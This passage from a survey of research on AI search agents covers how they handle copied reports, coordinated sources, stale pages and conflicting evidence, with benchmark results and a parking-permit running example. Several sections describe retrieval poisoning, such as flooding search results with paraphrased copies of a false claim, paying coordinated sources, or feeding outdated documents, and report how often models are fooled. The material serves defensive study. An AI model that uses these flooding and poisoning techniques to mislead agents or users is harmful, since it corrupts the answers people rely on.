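The difference arises because trimming leaves the remaining words in their original order, so most shingles survive, but changing one word can destroy five of them. The sentence "From Monday the council will charge drivers for every visitor permit" has seven shingles. Replacing "charge" with "bill" leaves only two of them intact and lowers the similarity to 2/12, or 0.17. The median similarity to the originals was 0.81 for the edited reprints and 0.04 to 0.06 for the rewrites.

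### What models do with copies

Metales and colleagues tested whether models discount copied reports by asking four models whether made-up statements about invented people were true. Two were small open models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and phi4 (14 billion), and two were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read one or more reports from invented outlets, sometimes with a note that they all came from one wire story. The table gives the percentage of 80 false statements that each model accepted.

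| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Ten identical reports, ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three differently worded reports | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three identical reports with the note | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
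| Three differently worded reports with a similar note | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

The models could not know which statements were false, and they accepted the true ones at nearly the same rates. The figures therefore measure how strongly each kind of evidence persuades a model, not how well the model can tell true statements from false ones.

A model that recognised copies would accept three identical reports about as often as one. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted statements far more often after three. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64 to 76 per cent is not statistically significant, since 22 statements gained acceptance and 12 lost it. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every statement after a single report, so copies could barely raise its rate. The drop at ten copies in the two small models is harder to explain. When the researchers used unrelated reports to pad three copies to the length of ten, phi4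 still accepted 93 per cent, so input length can't explain its drop.

The note had no significant effect on the small models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to it. Three copies are worth one report, so acceptance should have dropped to about 64 per cent, the rate for one report. Instead it dropped to zero, and the model rejected all the true statements as well. When the researchers allowed the answer "Unsure", the model gave it every time, which is reasonable for a single unconfirmed report. Still, a mistaken note of this kind could make a model reject correct news. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model.

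Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false statement once the three reports differed in wording. This fits Langlois and Seignobos's view that identical text is a sign of copying and some divergence is a sign of separate observers. That inference was safer when a person had to spend an hour rewording a text. Llama 3.2, by contrast, was persuaded more by exact copies. In a separate test with retrieved documents, *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also found that redundant paraphrases can change a model's answer. Openly conflicting evidence reduced the effect without removing it, and larger models changed their answers less.

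Repetition can even outweigh models' preference for official sources. Schuster and colleagues gave models one table from a government agency and two identical tables from social media that conflicted with it. When the two tables carried different usernames, all 13 open models they tested switched to the social media version, with an average shift of 33.9 percentage points. The models were responding to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. The shift was still 30.0 points when both tables carried the same username, but only 6.2 points when a single table named both users, and in that case the models still preferred the government's version.

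An instruction that simple repetition should not influence the choice weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original preference. Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, by minimising

loss = 0.2 × D(original, once ‖ trained, once) + 0.8 × D(original, once ‖ trained, twice)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. "Once" and "twice" are how many times one of the two conflicting tables appears. The larger term pushes the trained model to answer a repeated table as the original model answered a single one, and the smaller term discourages changes to its other answers. With a prompt to consider credibility added, the shift from repeating an unattributed table against a government one fell by 79.2 per cent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference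 for the government. None of the tests included sources that drew on separate evidence, so it is unknown whether the trained model would still respond to real corroboration.

Some newer models can use information about which pages cite which. In one of its tests, *LaunderBench* gave twelve models sets of neutrally written pages about invented facts, with the citations between pages visible. Each set had two versions that differed in only two citations. The pages all led back to a single origin in one version and to two origins in the other. The first two columns of figures show how many of 100 claims a model presented as established, and the last column shows how often it correctly named the origin when there was only one.

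| | One origin | Two origins | Origin correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 | 100 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 59 |

Of the twelve models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave answers that depended strongly on the citations. GPT-4.1 could usually name the single origin but still presented 89 of the 100 claims as fact, so identifying a copy and discounting it are separate skills. In a related test with weak origins, such as an anonymous guess, GPT-4o-mini accepted 22 of 30 claims even when given a map of the citations. It accepted none when told outright that the source was weak. These tests are easier than reading the live web, where a page that copies another often doesn't link to it.

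Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search* gives a secondhand account of one such test. It reports that the models easily spotted an isolated false page, but their average accuracy dropped by 22 points when several fake pages around the real source repeated the same falsehood. Two models, GLM 5.2 and Qwen3.8, were reportedly never fooled. The article credits an unnamed developer and cites no paper, so the figures deserve little weight.

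### Giving the model one report per chain

Because the note did not help the small models, Metales and colleagues changed the evidence instead. They simulated a month of news in which each false claim arrived as one original and ten copies, and showed the model only the earliest report from each chain the detector had found. Acceptance of false claims fell from 56 to 35 per cent for Llama 3.2, from 57 to 33 for phi4, from 63 to 47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 75 to 65 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 percentage points.

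The gain was limited because one missed copy is enough to look like a second source. If the detector catches each copy with probability 0.92, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 per cent. Someone who wants a false claim believed can therefore improve the odds by publishing more copies. The filter did not help against reworded copies.

To catch those, the researchers compared names instead of phrases. A rewrite keeps most of the people, places, dates and amounts in the original, whereas a second reporter usually adds some of her own. They calculated

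novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later report

and treated a report as a copy if its novelty was below 0.4. If an article about parking has ten such items and only two are new, its novelty is 0.2 and it counts as a copy. The test caught 91 per cent of phi4's rewrites, and 74 per cent when phi4 had instructions to add invented details. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

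The test did much worse on human writing. It recognised only 11 of 63 cases in which journalists had written up the same agency story or press release in their own way, because journalists tend to add names and figures. In the parking example, the test could miss the shared source if each newspaper quoted a different councillor.

Metales and colleagues then ran both detectors on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. The table gives the percentage of false claims that the two small models accepted.

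| How the false claim spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| Machine rewrites | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| Machine rewrites with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |

The reductions are large, though the first row overstates the method's effectiveness because the same detector had originally found those chains of reprints. The filter lowered the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 points for phi4 and about 10 points for Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 had needed repetition to accept true claims as well as false ones.

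### When copies crowd out the original

A filter can only work on pages the agent has retrieved, and copies can keep the best page out of the results. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested this with search agents on 21 million Wikipedia passages. The questions needed several lookups, and each search returned three passages. The researchers added paraphrased copies of a false answer to the collection and left the passage with the true answer in place. Eight copies overturned 58 to 73 per cent of previously correct answers across five general models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and seven agents trained specifically to search.

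The copies filled the top of the results, and the agents searched less. One trained agent, Search-R1, cut its searches from about 2.5 per question to 1.9. The three agents that the researchers examined in detail reached the true passage in 53 to 72 per cent of runs with one copy in the collection, but in only 20 to 31 per cent with eight. When agents reached it, they gave the false answer in 25 to 34 per cent of cases with eight copies, no more often than with one. When they didn't reach it, they gave the false answer in 70 to 85 per cent. The questions on which an agent found the passage may also have been easier, so this comparison probably overstates how much finding it helped.

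Removing near-duplicates from the results made no improvement. Yang and colleagues had more success with training that taught an agent to look up the intermediate facts in a question and penalised wrong answers more than abstentions. In Qwen2.5-7B, eight copies then overturned 28.9 per cent of correct answers, compared with 58.8 per cent in the untrained model. Even so, the trained agent reached the true passage in only about a quarter of runs and answered 16.7 per cent of questions correctly, up from 5.5 per cent. (The questions are hard for models of this kind, which answered only 17 to 26 per cent correctly with no copies present.)

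Our resident's agent could fail in the same way. After finding five pages that all give £3, it might answer without searching for the council's minutes.

### Sources that coordinate without copying

Two sources can also falsely corroborate each other when neither has copied the other. Suppose a company wants residents to use its car park, so it pays a blogger and a forum member to complain about a £3 permit charge. The two complaints share no sentences, and each has its own anecdotes and names, but the second adds no more evidence than a copy would, because the company would have paid for it whether or not the charge existed.

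Metales and colleagues included coordinated sources in their tests, and none of their methods detected the coordination. On the real articles, phi4 accepted 62 per cent of the claims backed by these sources when it saw all the reports and 61 per cent when it saw one per chain. Llama 3.2 accepted 30 per cent either way. A simple rule that accepted any claim with two separate chains behind it accepted 99 per cent, because the coordinated sources provide two separate chains.

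Langlois and Seignobos warned that separately written documents may not be independent if their authors shared an interest, a vanity or a prejudice. They regarded independence as certain only when the authors belonged to different groups and worked under different conditions. To check this, an agent has to research the authors as well as compare their texts. Metales and colleagues suggest looking at who owns the outlets, how soon one report followed another, and whether the reports share errors or quotations. They tested only shared quotations, which alone identified machine rewrites barely better than chance. Two people who had agreed on a story could avoid some of the other signals by posting a week apart and inventing different details.

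## When a page that was once right no longer applies

An honest, well-informed and independent source can still mislead a reader if the facts have changed since its author wrote it. The city's page about free visitor permits, for example, may have been right for years. A page is stale if it was correct when written but no longer applies at the date of the question.

### Which date is it?

Pages carry several dates, and it is easy to take one for another. Suppose the resident asks her question in December 2026. Her agent finds a visitors' guide on the tourist office's website, which describes the permits as free and ends with the line "Last updated November 2026". The guide could have this history:

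| Kind of date | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The council made visitor permits free | March 2022 |
| Information gathered | The guide's author read the council's page | May 2022 |
| Publication | The tourist office put the guide online | June 2022 |
| End of validity | A charge of £3 a day replaced the free permits | 1 April 2026 |
| Last edit | A colleague corrected a phone number | 3 November 2026 |
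| Storage | The search engine saved its copy of the guide | 20 November 2026 |

The only date on the guide shows when the phone number was changed. An agent that assumes the date also applies to the price will treat information from 2022 as a month old, and so as recent as the blogger's post. Such edits are common. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, cite earlier work that found most updates to web pages are minor, though even correcting a typo resets the date.

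An old page can still be right. The order that defines the city's permit zones might date from 2009 and remain in force because no later order has changed it. What matters is the validity period of each statement, which is the span of time during which it holds. A statement applies to a question if

start of validity ≤ date the question is about < end of validity

The period for "visitor permits are free" runs from March 2022 to the end of March 2026. The guide gives the wrong price for today, but the right one if the resident is contesting a fine from the summer of 2025. In that case, the blogger's newer post would mislead her. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, agents sometimes used current data even though the task set an earlier cut-off date. This was most noticeable with Hy4 Preview. The start of the period matters too. Yesterday's press release about a £4 charge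 from next April would be the newest page in the results, but the charge wouldn't apply yet.

### Finding out when a statement stopped being true

The date a page stopped applying is usually the hardest date to find, because the author didn't know it when writing. The evidence for it is mostly in later documents.

An investigator can start with the text. If the guide promises a tram line "next spring" and the line opened in 2023, nobody has revised that passage since. Langlois and Seignobos date undated documents in much the same way. She also looks for a notice that the document has been withdrawn, replaced or repealed. A notice is nearly conclusive, but its absence proves little, since the tourist office may not know that the price has changed.

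Archived snapshots and version histories show which parts of a page changed. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many pages, and wikis, code repositories and some legislation sites publish every version. If the sentence about free permits is identical in the copies from June 2022 and November 2026, the recent edit didn't change it. Software can make these comparisons in bulk. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used a diff algorithm to find sentences that differed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and collected 96,124 questions about facts that had changed. A small language model distinguished factual changes from changes in wording with 96.8 per cent accuracy.

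The most useful step is to search for a newer document that replaces the old one. The investigator asks who can change the price and looks for anything that body has issued since 2022. In the council's minutes for November 2025, she finds the vote to charge £3 from April, so she knows when the old price ends and what the new one is. If a thorough search turns up nothing, she has some reason to think the old statement still holds.

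An agent can do only part of this with its usual tools. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) served test pages containing secret codes from their own web servers, asked commercial search services about the pages, and checked which codes came back. They tested OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services through gpt-5-mini, claude-sonnet-5 and grok-4.3. The table combines their results with the features search tools commonly offer.

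| Clue | Can the agent get it? |
|---|---|
| Dates and notices in the visible text | Usually, if it opens the page |
| Publication date as a separate field | With some search tools, for some pages |
| Dates in a hidden data block (JSON-LD) | No, with any of the three services |
| A notice that a script adds to the page | No, with any of the three services |
| Time at which the service fetched its copy | Only with Anthropic's tool |
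| Archived copies and version histories | Only as further pages to find and open |
| Successor document | Yes, by searching again |

Many news sites put their publication and edit dates in JSON-LD, which is structured data in a page's source code, so an agent may miss a date that the publisher provided. About 40 per cent of the popular homepages that Chen and colleagues checked contained JSON-LD.

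Stored copies add a delay. After the researchers changed a test page, OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could give the old content for a day or more. The researchers also tested Anthropic's service on 90 public homepages that change often. In 65 per cent of its answers the copy was more than an hour old, and in 7 per cent it was more than a week old. Even after OpenAI's service had fetched the new version of a page, about 60 per cent of its follow-up answers were still outdated. A day's delay hardly matters for a price that lasts four years, but it could produce the wrong answer on the morning the charge begins, and most services would give the agent no way to tell.

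### One outdated document against a correct answer

Early experiments showed that models struggle even when they are given the old and new versions together. Ouyang and colleagues gave models the last-modified time of each passage and told them to prioritise the most current information. Llama 3.1 70B answered 93 per cent of questions correctly when it read the right passage and two others on a similar subject. When an outdated passage replaced one of those two, it answered 81 per cent correctly, and its share of wrong answers rose from 4 to 14 per cent (it declined to answer the rest). Qwen2.5 7B's share of correct answers fell from 77 to 54 per cent.

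In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) numbered every statement and told the model that a higher number replaces a lower one. Given the latest statement and three unrelated ones, both of their models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the obsolete version replaced one of the unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B answered 44.6 per cent correctly and Qwen3-14B 87.8 per cent. The models' own knowledge may explain part of the drop, because many of the new facts were invented while the obsolete ones were true in the real world, such as that Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*.

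Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, removed the new version altogether to test whether a model that already has the right answer will give it up for an outdated document. They collected 317 reversals of official positions: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one, the US Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended four decades in which courts had deferred to federal agencies under *Chevron*. For each reversal, the researchers used dated official sources to write an outdated and an up-to-date "document". Each was a single line with a year and a recommendation, which gives a suspicious reader much less to check than a real page would.

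They measured the poisoning rate:

P = correct answers lost after reading the outdated document / questions answered correctly without a document

Llama-3.1-8B answered 53 of the medical questions correctly without a document. It lost 16 of those answers, or 30 per cent, after reading an outdated line with a neutral heading that gave only "Retrieved documentation" and the year. Qwen2.5-7B lost 37 per cent of its correct answers. When the researchers added an instruction to use the documentation and, "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation", the rates rose to 66 per cent for Llama and 75 per cent for Qwen. These higher rates partly measure obedience, since the user has told the model to follow the text that misleads it. The lower rates are better evidence of misplaced trust and are the relevant ones for an agent with no such instruction, though many RAG systems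 do include an instruction to answer from the documents.

With the instruction, larger models were no safer overall. The table gives the percentage of correct answers lost in each field.

| | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 | 20 | 29 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91 | 35 | 17 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 62 | 35 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85 | 61 | 25 | 41 |

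GPT-5.5 gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers, or 89 per cent, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues do not specify which instruction the model received. They report these figures next to the rates for the instructed condition, so they can't safely be compared with the 30 and 37 per cent.

Six open models corrected 97 to 100 per cent of their earlier mistakes when they read current medical guidance with the same instruction to follow it. But some of them barely distinguished current documents from outdated ones. Llama-3.1-70B accepted nearly every current document, but it also abandoned nine in ten of its correct medical answers after reading an outdated one.

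The models did not reliably act on their doubts either. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B in a separate prompt about the status of the 87 outdated medical lines, it labelled 76 of them "uncertain". In 49 of those 76 cases it had known the right answer in every comparison, but it still failed in 36 of the 49 after reading the outdated line with the instruction to follow it. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated lines as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones.

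Doing without documents would not solve the problem, because a model's memory goes stale too. With no document to read, GPT-4o answered every question about long-settled medical reversals correctly, but only 76 per cent of those about recent reversals. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 100 to 87 per cent. (The recent questions may also have been harder.)

### When only the date of the question changes

In those tests the outdated and current documents recommended different things, so a model might have preferred one for its content. To exclude this, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals with a known end date and showed each model the same historical evidence twice. The first time, the question bore a date on which the evidence was still valid. The second time, it bore a later date. Nothing else differed. Their measure, the applicability gap, is

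G = share of old answers while the evidence is valid − share of old answers after it has lapsed

A model scores 1 if it gives the old answer for exactly as long as that answer applies, and 0 if it always follows the evidence or always ignores it.

| | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
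| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one for 6 of the 50 items. When the prompt also stated when the evidence stopped applying, the model did so for all 50.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models have temporal information but don't reliably use it. A simpler explanation for part of the low scores with dates alone is that the dates don't show whether the guidance has changed. If guidance dates from 2015 and the question from 2024, a model could know about a change in between only from its training, and Llama 3.1's training data end in December 2023. A careful person wouldn't know from the dates either, and would look for newer guidance. The large models could compare dates well once they had the right ones.

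A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers copied a model's internal activations for the question's date from the prompt where the evidence was valid into the one where it had lapsed. In Qwen2.5-72B, this moved the preference between the two answers by 23.08 logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities), compared with 23.07 when they changed the date in the prompt. Copying the activations for the document's date moved it by only 0.04. Some of the components involved also took part in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. The researchers chose 20 items on which the model already behaved as expected, so the experiment helps explain how the model succeeds but doesn't measure how often it does.

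An agent should therefore look for the end date and write it beside the passage. "Free permits, in force until 31 March 2026" is far more useful to a large model than "Free permits, published 2022". Explicit labels help in other tests too. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that deleting markers such as "[OUTDATED]" from an earlier test of stale facts lowered the accuracy of ordinary retrieval systems by up to 14 percentage points. Small models are less dependable even with an explicit date, as the table shows.

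### Why "prefer the newest" fails

An obvious shortcut is to put newer pages first. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model reads them. It gives each document the score

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement

Similarity measures how closely the document matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Replacement is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about superseding another, and 0 otherwise.

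Each question had one current document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. The resulting rates were still between 53 and 61 per cent. Without dates, three of the four rates fell by 1 to 4 points and one rose slightly. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document.

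The parking example shows how a wrong date can put an outdated page first. Suppose the collection covers 2016 to 2026. The tourist guide has a similarity of 0.85 and, because of the corrected phone number, a recency of 1, so it scores 0.425 + 0.5 = 0.925. The council's minutes from November 2025 cover many subjects and have a similarity of only 0.7. Their recency is 0.9, and they gain 0.1 because they record that the charge replaces the free permits, so they score 0.35 + 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.90. The guide, with the old price, therefore ranks above the minutes. Had the program used 2022, when the guide's author gathered his information, the guide would have scored 0.725 and ranked below them.

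Favouring recent pages can also push out good ones, because many true statements are on pages that nobody has had a reason to edit. When Ouyang and colleagues weighted their search engine towards recent documents, the chance of an outdated document appearing in the top five results fell from 88 to 50 per cent, but the chance of finding the current one also fell, from 87 to 70 per cent.

Language models favour passages with recent dates even when nobody asks them to. Fang and colleagues added invented publication dates, unrelated to the content, to search passages and had seven older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, rank the passages by relevance. Every model moved passages with recent dates up the list, in one case by 95 places. The average date of the top ten became up to 4.8 years more recent.

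Benchmarks can hide this weakness. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that nearly every misleading document in the *HoH* questions and a similar set was older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by always choosing the newest. They built a harder test from 144 questions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8 per cent correctly when given only the correct evidence, 64.6 per cent when outdated pages were added, and 55.6 per cent when the mixture included pages, mostly newer, that answered a slightly different question. For example, one question asked who has won the most Grammys for Album of the Year, and one such page named Taylor Swift, who holds the record among artists but not necessarily among everyone who receives the award, including sound engineers.

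Hu and colleagues also put new dates on old pages, as some websites do to attract clicks, and added invented claims. GPT-5.4-mini then answered 43.1 per cent of questions correctly. This rose to 57.6 per cent when a model first judged each document's relevance and reliability and whether it met the exact terms of the question. The same step helped Qwen3.8-27B but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 34.8 to 19.8 per cent, so its benefit depends on how well the model judges the documents.

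Recency is still useful for deciding which pages to check first. To choose between them, the agent should ask which statement's validity period includes the date of the question. (Sources can also disagree for reasons unrelated to time, and then no date will settle the matter.)

### Search agents and facts that have changed

Agents with live search do fairly well when the question points to the fact that may have changed. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues tested six models on questions about same-day BBC News reports. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* (2026), a secondhand account, four of the six answered more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash did best with 95.6 per cent. The most common cause of error was failing to retrieve the right article.

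Hu and colleagues found the opposite weakness with harder questions about changing facts. GPT-5.4 answered 70.1 per cent correctly with its own search tool and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6 per cent, and they failed mostly after retrieving the evidence they needed. The difference makes sense, since a story from this morning has few outdated versions online that could be confused with it. Hu and colleagues also found that 76 per cent of the errors in the benchmarks' own reference answers arose because the right answer had since changed.

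Agents are more likely to give an outdated answer if they don't open a page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club. Given the same search results, seven configurations of six models gave outdated answers in 6.4 per cent of cases when they opened no page, and in 1.3 per cent when they opened a page and cited it. In a separate run, five months after Enrique Lores had become chief executive of PayPal, GPT-5.6 Luna used its own search tool and wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss still held the job. It had searched only PayPal's official website, opened none of the 18 results, and cited an old article there that had presumably been true when it was published.

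Opening pages may not be the whole explanation, because agents may open more pages on some kinds of question than on others. But when Walters and colleagues put the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt, gemma-4-31b endorsed none of 50 outdated claims about sport, compared with 14 when it had to find the page itself.

Often the user doesn't mention the fact that has changed. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for a Normandy itinerary. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027, although it easily found the closure when the researchers asked about it directly.

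The researchers tested eight models on recent deaths and departures from office. For example, they asked directly whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, was alive. They also asked indirectly, without naming him, for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword. They kept only the indirect requests for which the model, with search switched off, recommended the person all three times. The results therefore apply to cases in which the model's memory points to the wrong answer, and the error rate on ordinary requests is presumably lower. The table shows the percentage of correct responses with each company's own search tool and high reasoning effort.

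| | Deaths, direct | Deaths, indirect | Offices, direct | Offices, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 92 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 69 | 96 | 85.7 |

Across the models with their own search tools, the median gap on deaths was 40.5 points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. To find the cause, Phukan and colleagues gave all the models the same search tool and read the logs. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort, in at least three-quarters of the failures on deaths, the model never issued a query that could have revealed the death. More effort helped mainly because the models searched more, but even at high effort Claude Opus 4.7 issued no search for 23 per cent of these requests.

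Our resident would run this risk if she asked for a plan for her guests' weekend. The agent might remember that permits are free and recommend driving without checking the current price. Checking every assumption behind an answer would be slow, so Phukan and colleagues suggest considering both how likely each one is to have changed and how much the answer depends on it. For example, an author is unlikely to have died in any given month, but a suggestion that they write a foreword depends on their being alive.

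### Research on AI as an example

Sources in AI research go stale unusually fast. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies that appeared in the year to July 2026 and counted the days from the release of the newest model in each study to the study's appearance. The median was 281 days overall, 395 for the 25 journal articles, and 56 for the 14 preprints, which researchers post without waiting for review. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model already had a public successor. Only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

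A recently posted preprint could still rely on old evidence. In three of the preprints, all posted on 15 July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. Only seven of the 40 studies identified a model precisely enough to show which version was tested, so readers often couldn't tell exactly how old the evidence was.

Iacono picked the 40 studies by hand and coded them alone, using GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to help find and check them, so the figures describe only these studies. He points to a much larger audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, which covered more than 18,000 records and found a substantial gap between the tested models and the best available ones.

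He also separates the age of the model from what he calls claim currency, which is how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the technology has changed. A ranking of models can become outdated with the next release, whereas a finding about how much students trust chatbots may last for years. Wording also affects how long a claim stays true. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" stays true because it describes a past event, while a new model can falsify "Large language models achieve 68%" because that is a claim about the present.

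*Stale-Document Poisoning* needs the same care because it came out in September 2026, but most of its detailed measurements are on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024. An agent that cites it as evidence about current models would be treating its publication date as the date of the information. The newest model in the paper is GPT-5.5, but Ahmed and colleagues describe its results outside medicine as stress tests because the samples were too small to estimate how common the problem is.

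## What an agent should do when sources disagree

An agent can settle some disagreements by checking the sources' dates, but for others it has to find out why the sources differ. An agent that always picks the most likely answer will present unresolved debates as settled, while one that always presents both sides will treat typing errors as legitimate views.

### Why sources disagree

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, sorted search results into five categories and specified a suitable answer for each. The categories are no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research outcomes, outdated information, and misinformation. (*ConflictRAG* (2026) uses a coarser division into factual, temporal and opinion conflicts.)

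Their misinformation category covers both honest errors and deliberate falsehoods. It helps to separate these, because a clerk's typing error usually affects one figure, whereas a company that lies about one price may have lied about others and spread the same claim elsewhere. That gives five causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Parking example | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions under one name | One page gives the price of a visitor permit, another the price of a resident's permit | Give both prices and explain who pays which |
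| An outdated source | The tourist guide still lists visitor permits as free | Give the current price and perhaps mention the old one |
| Honest difference of finding or opinion | Two studies disagree on whether the charge reduced traffic | Describe both findings neutrally and name their sources |
| Error | A clerk typed £30 instead of £3 | Give the correct price |
| Deliberate falsehood | A car park company publishes an inflated permit price | Give the correct price and distrust the company's other claims |

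Cattan and colleagues distinguish complementary information from a real conflict by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers. For example, a person could accept both that buses are faster than cars and that cars are faster, if the claims are about different cities. The claims that fasting helps people with diabetes and that it doesn't are in real conflict, unless the studies examined different patients.

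Search excerpts often omit the context that shows whether sources disagree or describe different things. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the excerpts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which look contradictory, but the full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history. An agent should therefore open the pages before concluding that they conflict.

### Four possible responses

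An agent should **pick one side** when the question has a single answer and the agent can explain why the other source is wrong. For example, a council's vote to start charging for permits explains why an older page lists them as free. Finding more pages on one side is a much weaker reason to pick it, since they may all be copies.

An agent should report both answers when informed people disagree after seeing the same evidence, or when the answer depends on something the user left out, such as the parking zone. It should name who holds each view so that the reader can judge them.

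An agent should search further when it doesn't know why its sources disagree and a source that could explain the disagreement probably exists. If two pages give different prices, for example, the agent should look for the council's minutes before doing anything else.

An agent should **withhold judgement** when the question has a single answer but a reasonable search hasn't found it. It should still report what it found and where the user could ask.

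### Recognising the kind of disagreement

Cattan and colleagues tested whether models can tell these situations apart. They gathered 458 questions with about nine web pages each, using Google or an earlier collection of search results. Two annotators labelled each set of pages and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They found 161 sets with no conflict, 115 with complementary information, 115 with conflicting opinions or findings, 62 with outdated information and 5 with misinformation. The researchers chose questions likely to cause disagreement, so these shares don't show how common each kind is on the web. Five cases are also too few to test how models handle misinformation.

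Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 65.3 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-4o classified 59.2 per cent. A program that always answered "no conflict" would have scored 35 per cent.

The researchers then asked the models to answer the questions, and had a language model judge whether each answer treated the disagreement appropriately. The judge agreed with humans on 89 per cent of a sample. With an ordinary prompt, 59 to 68 per cent of answers passed, depending on the model. When the prompt named the correct category, 88 to 91 per cent passed. The table gives the percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode.

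| | Ordinary prompt | Model names the category first | Prompt gives the correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

The model could usually write a suitable answer once the kind of answer needed was identified. Without help, it did worst on real debates, where its faulty answers gave only one view or strongly favoured one. It also expressed doubt or listed alternatives when the sources agreed or one was out of date. Naming the category first doubled its score on debates but lowered it by a few points where there was no conflict.

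A second benchmark, *ConfRAG*, tests how well models report several views once they have the pages. In *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,814 questions on which internet users were likely to disagree, such as whether to avoid dairy products during a cold. They searched Google for each question and stopped once they had ten readable pages. GPT-4o extracted each page's answer and reasons, then grouped pages with the same answer. Human annotators checked the groups. The groups contradicted each other in 57.2 per cent of the questions.

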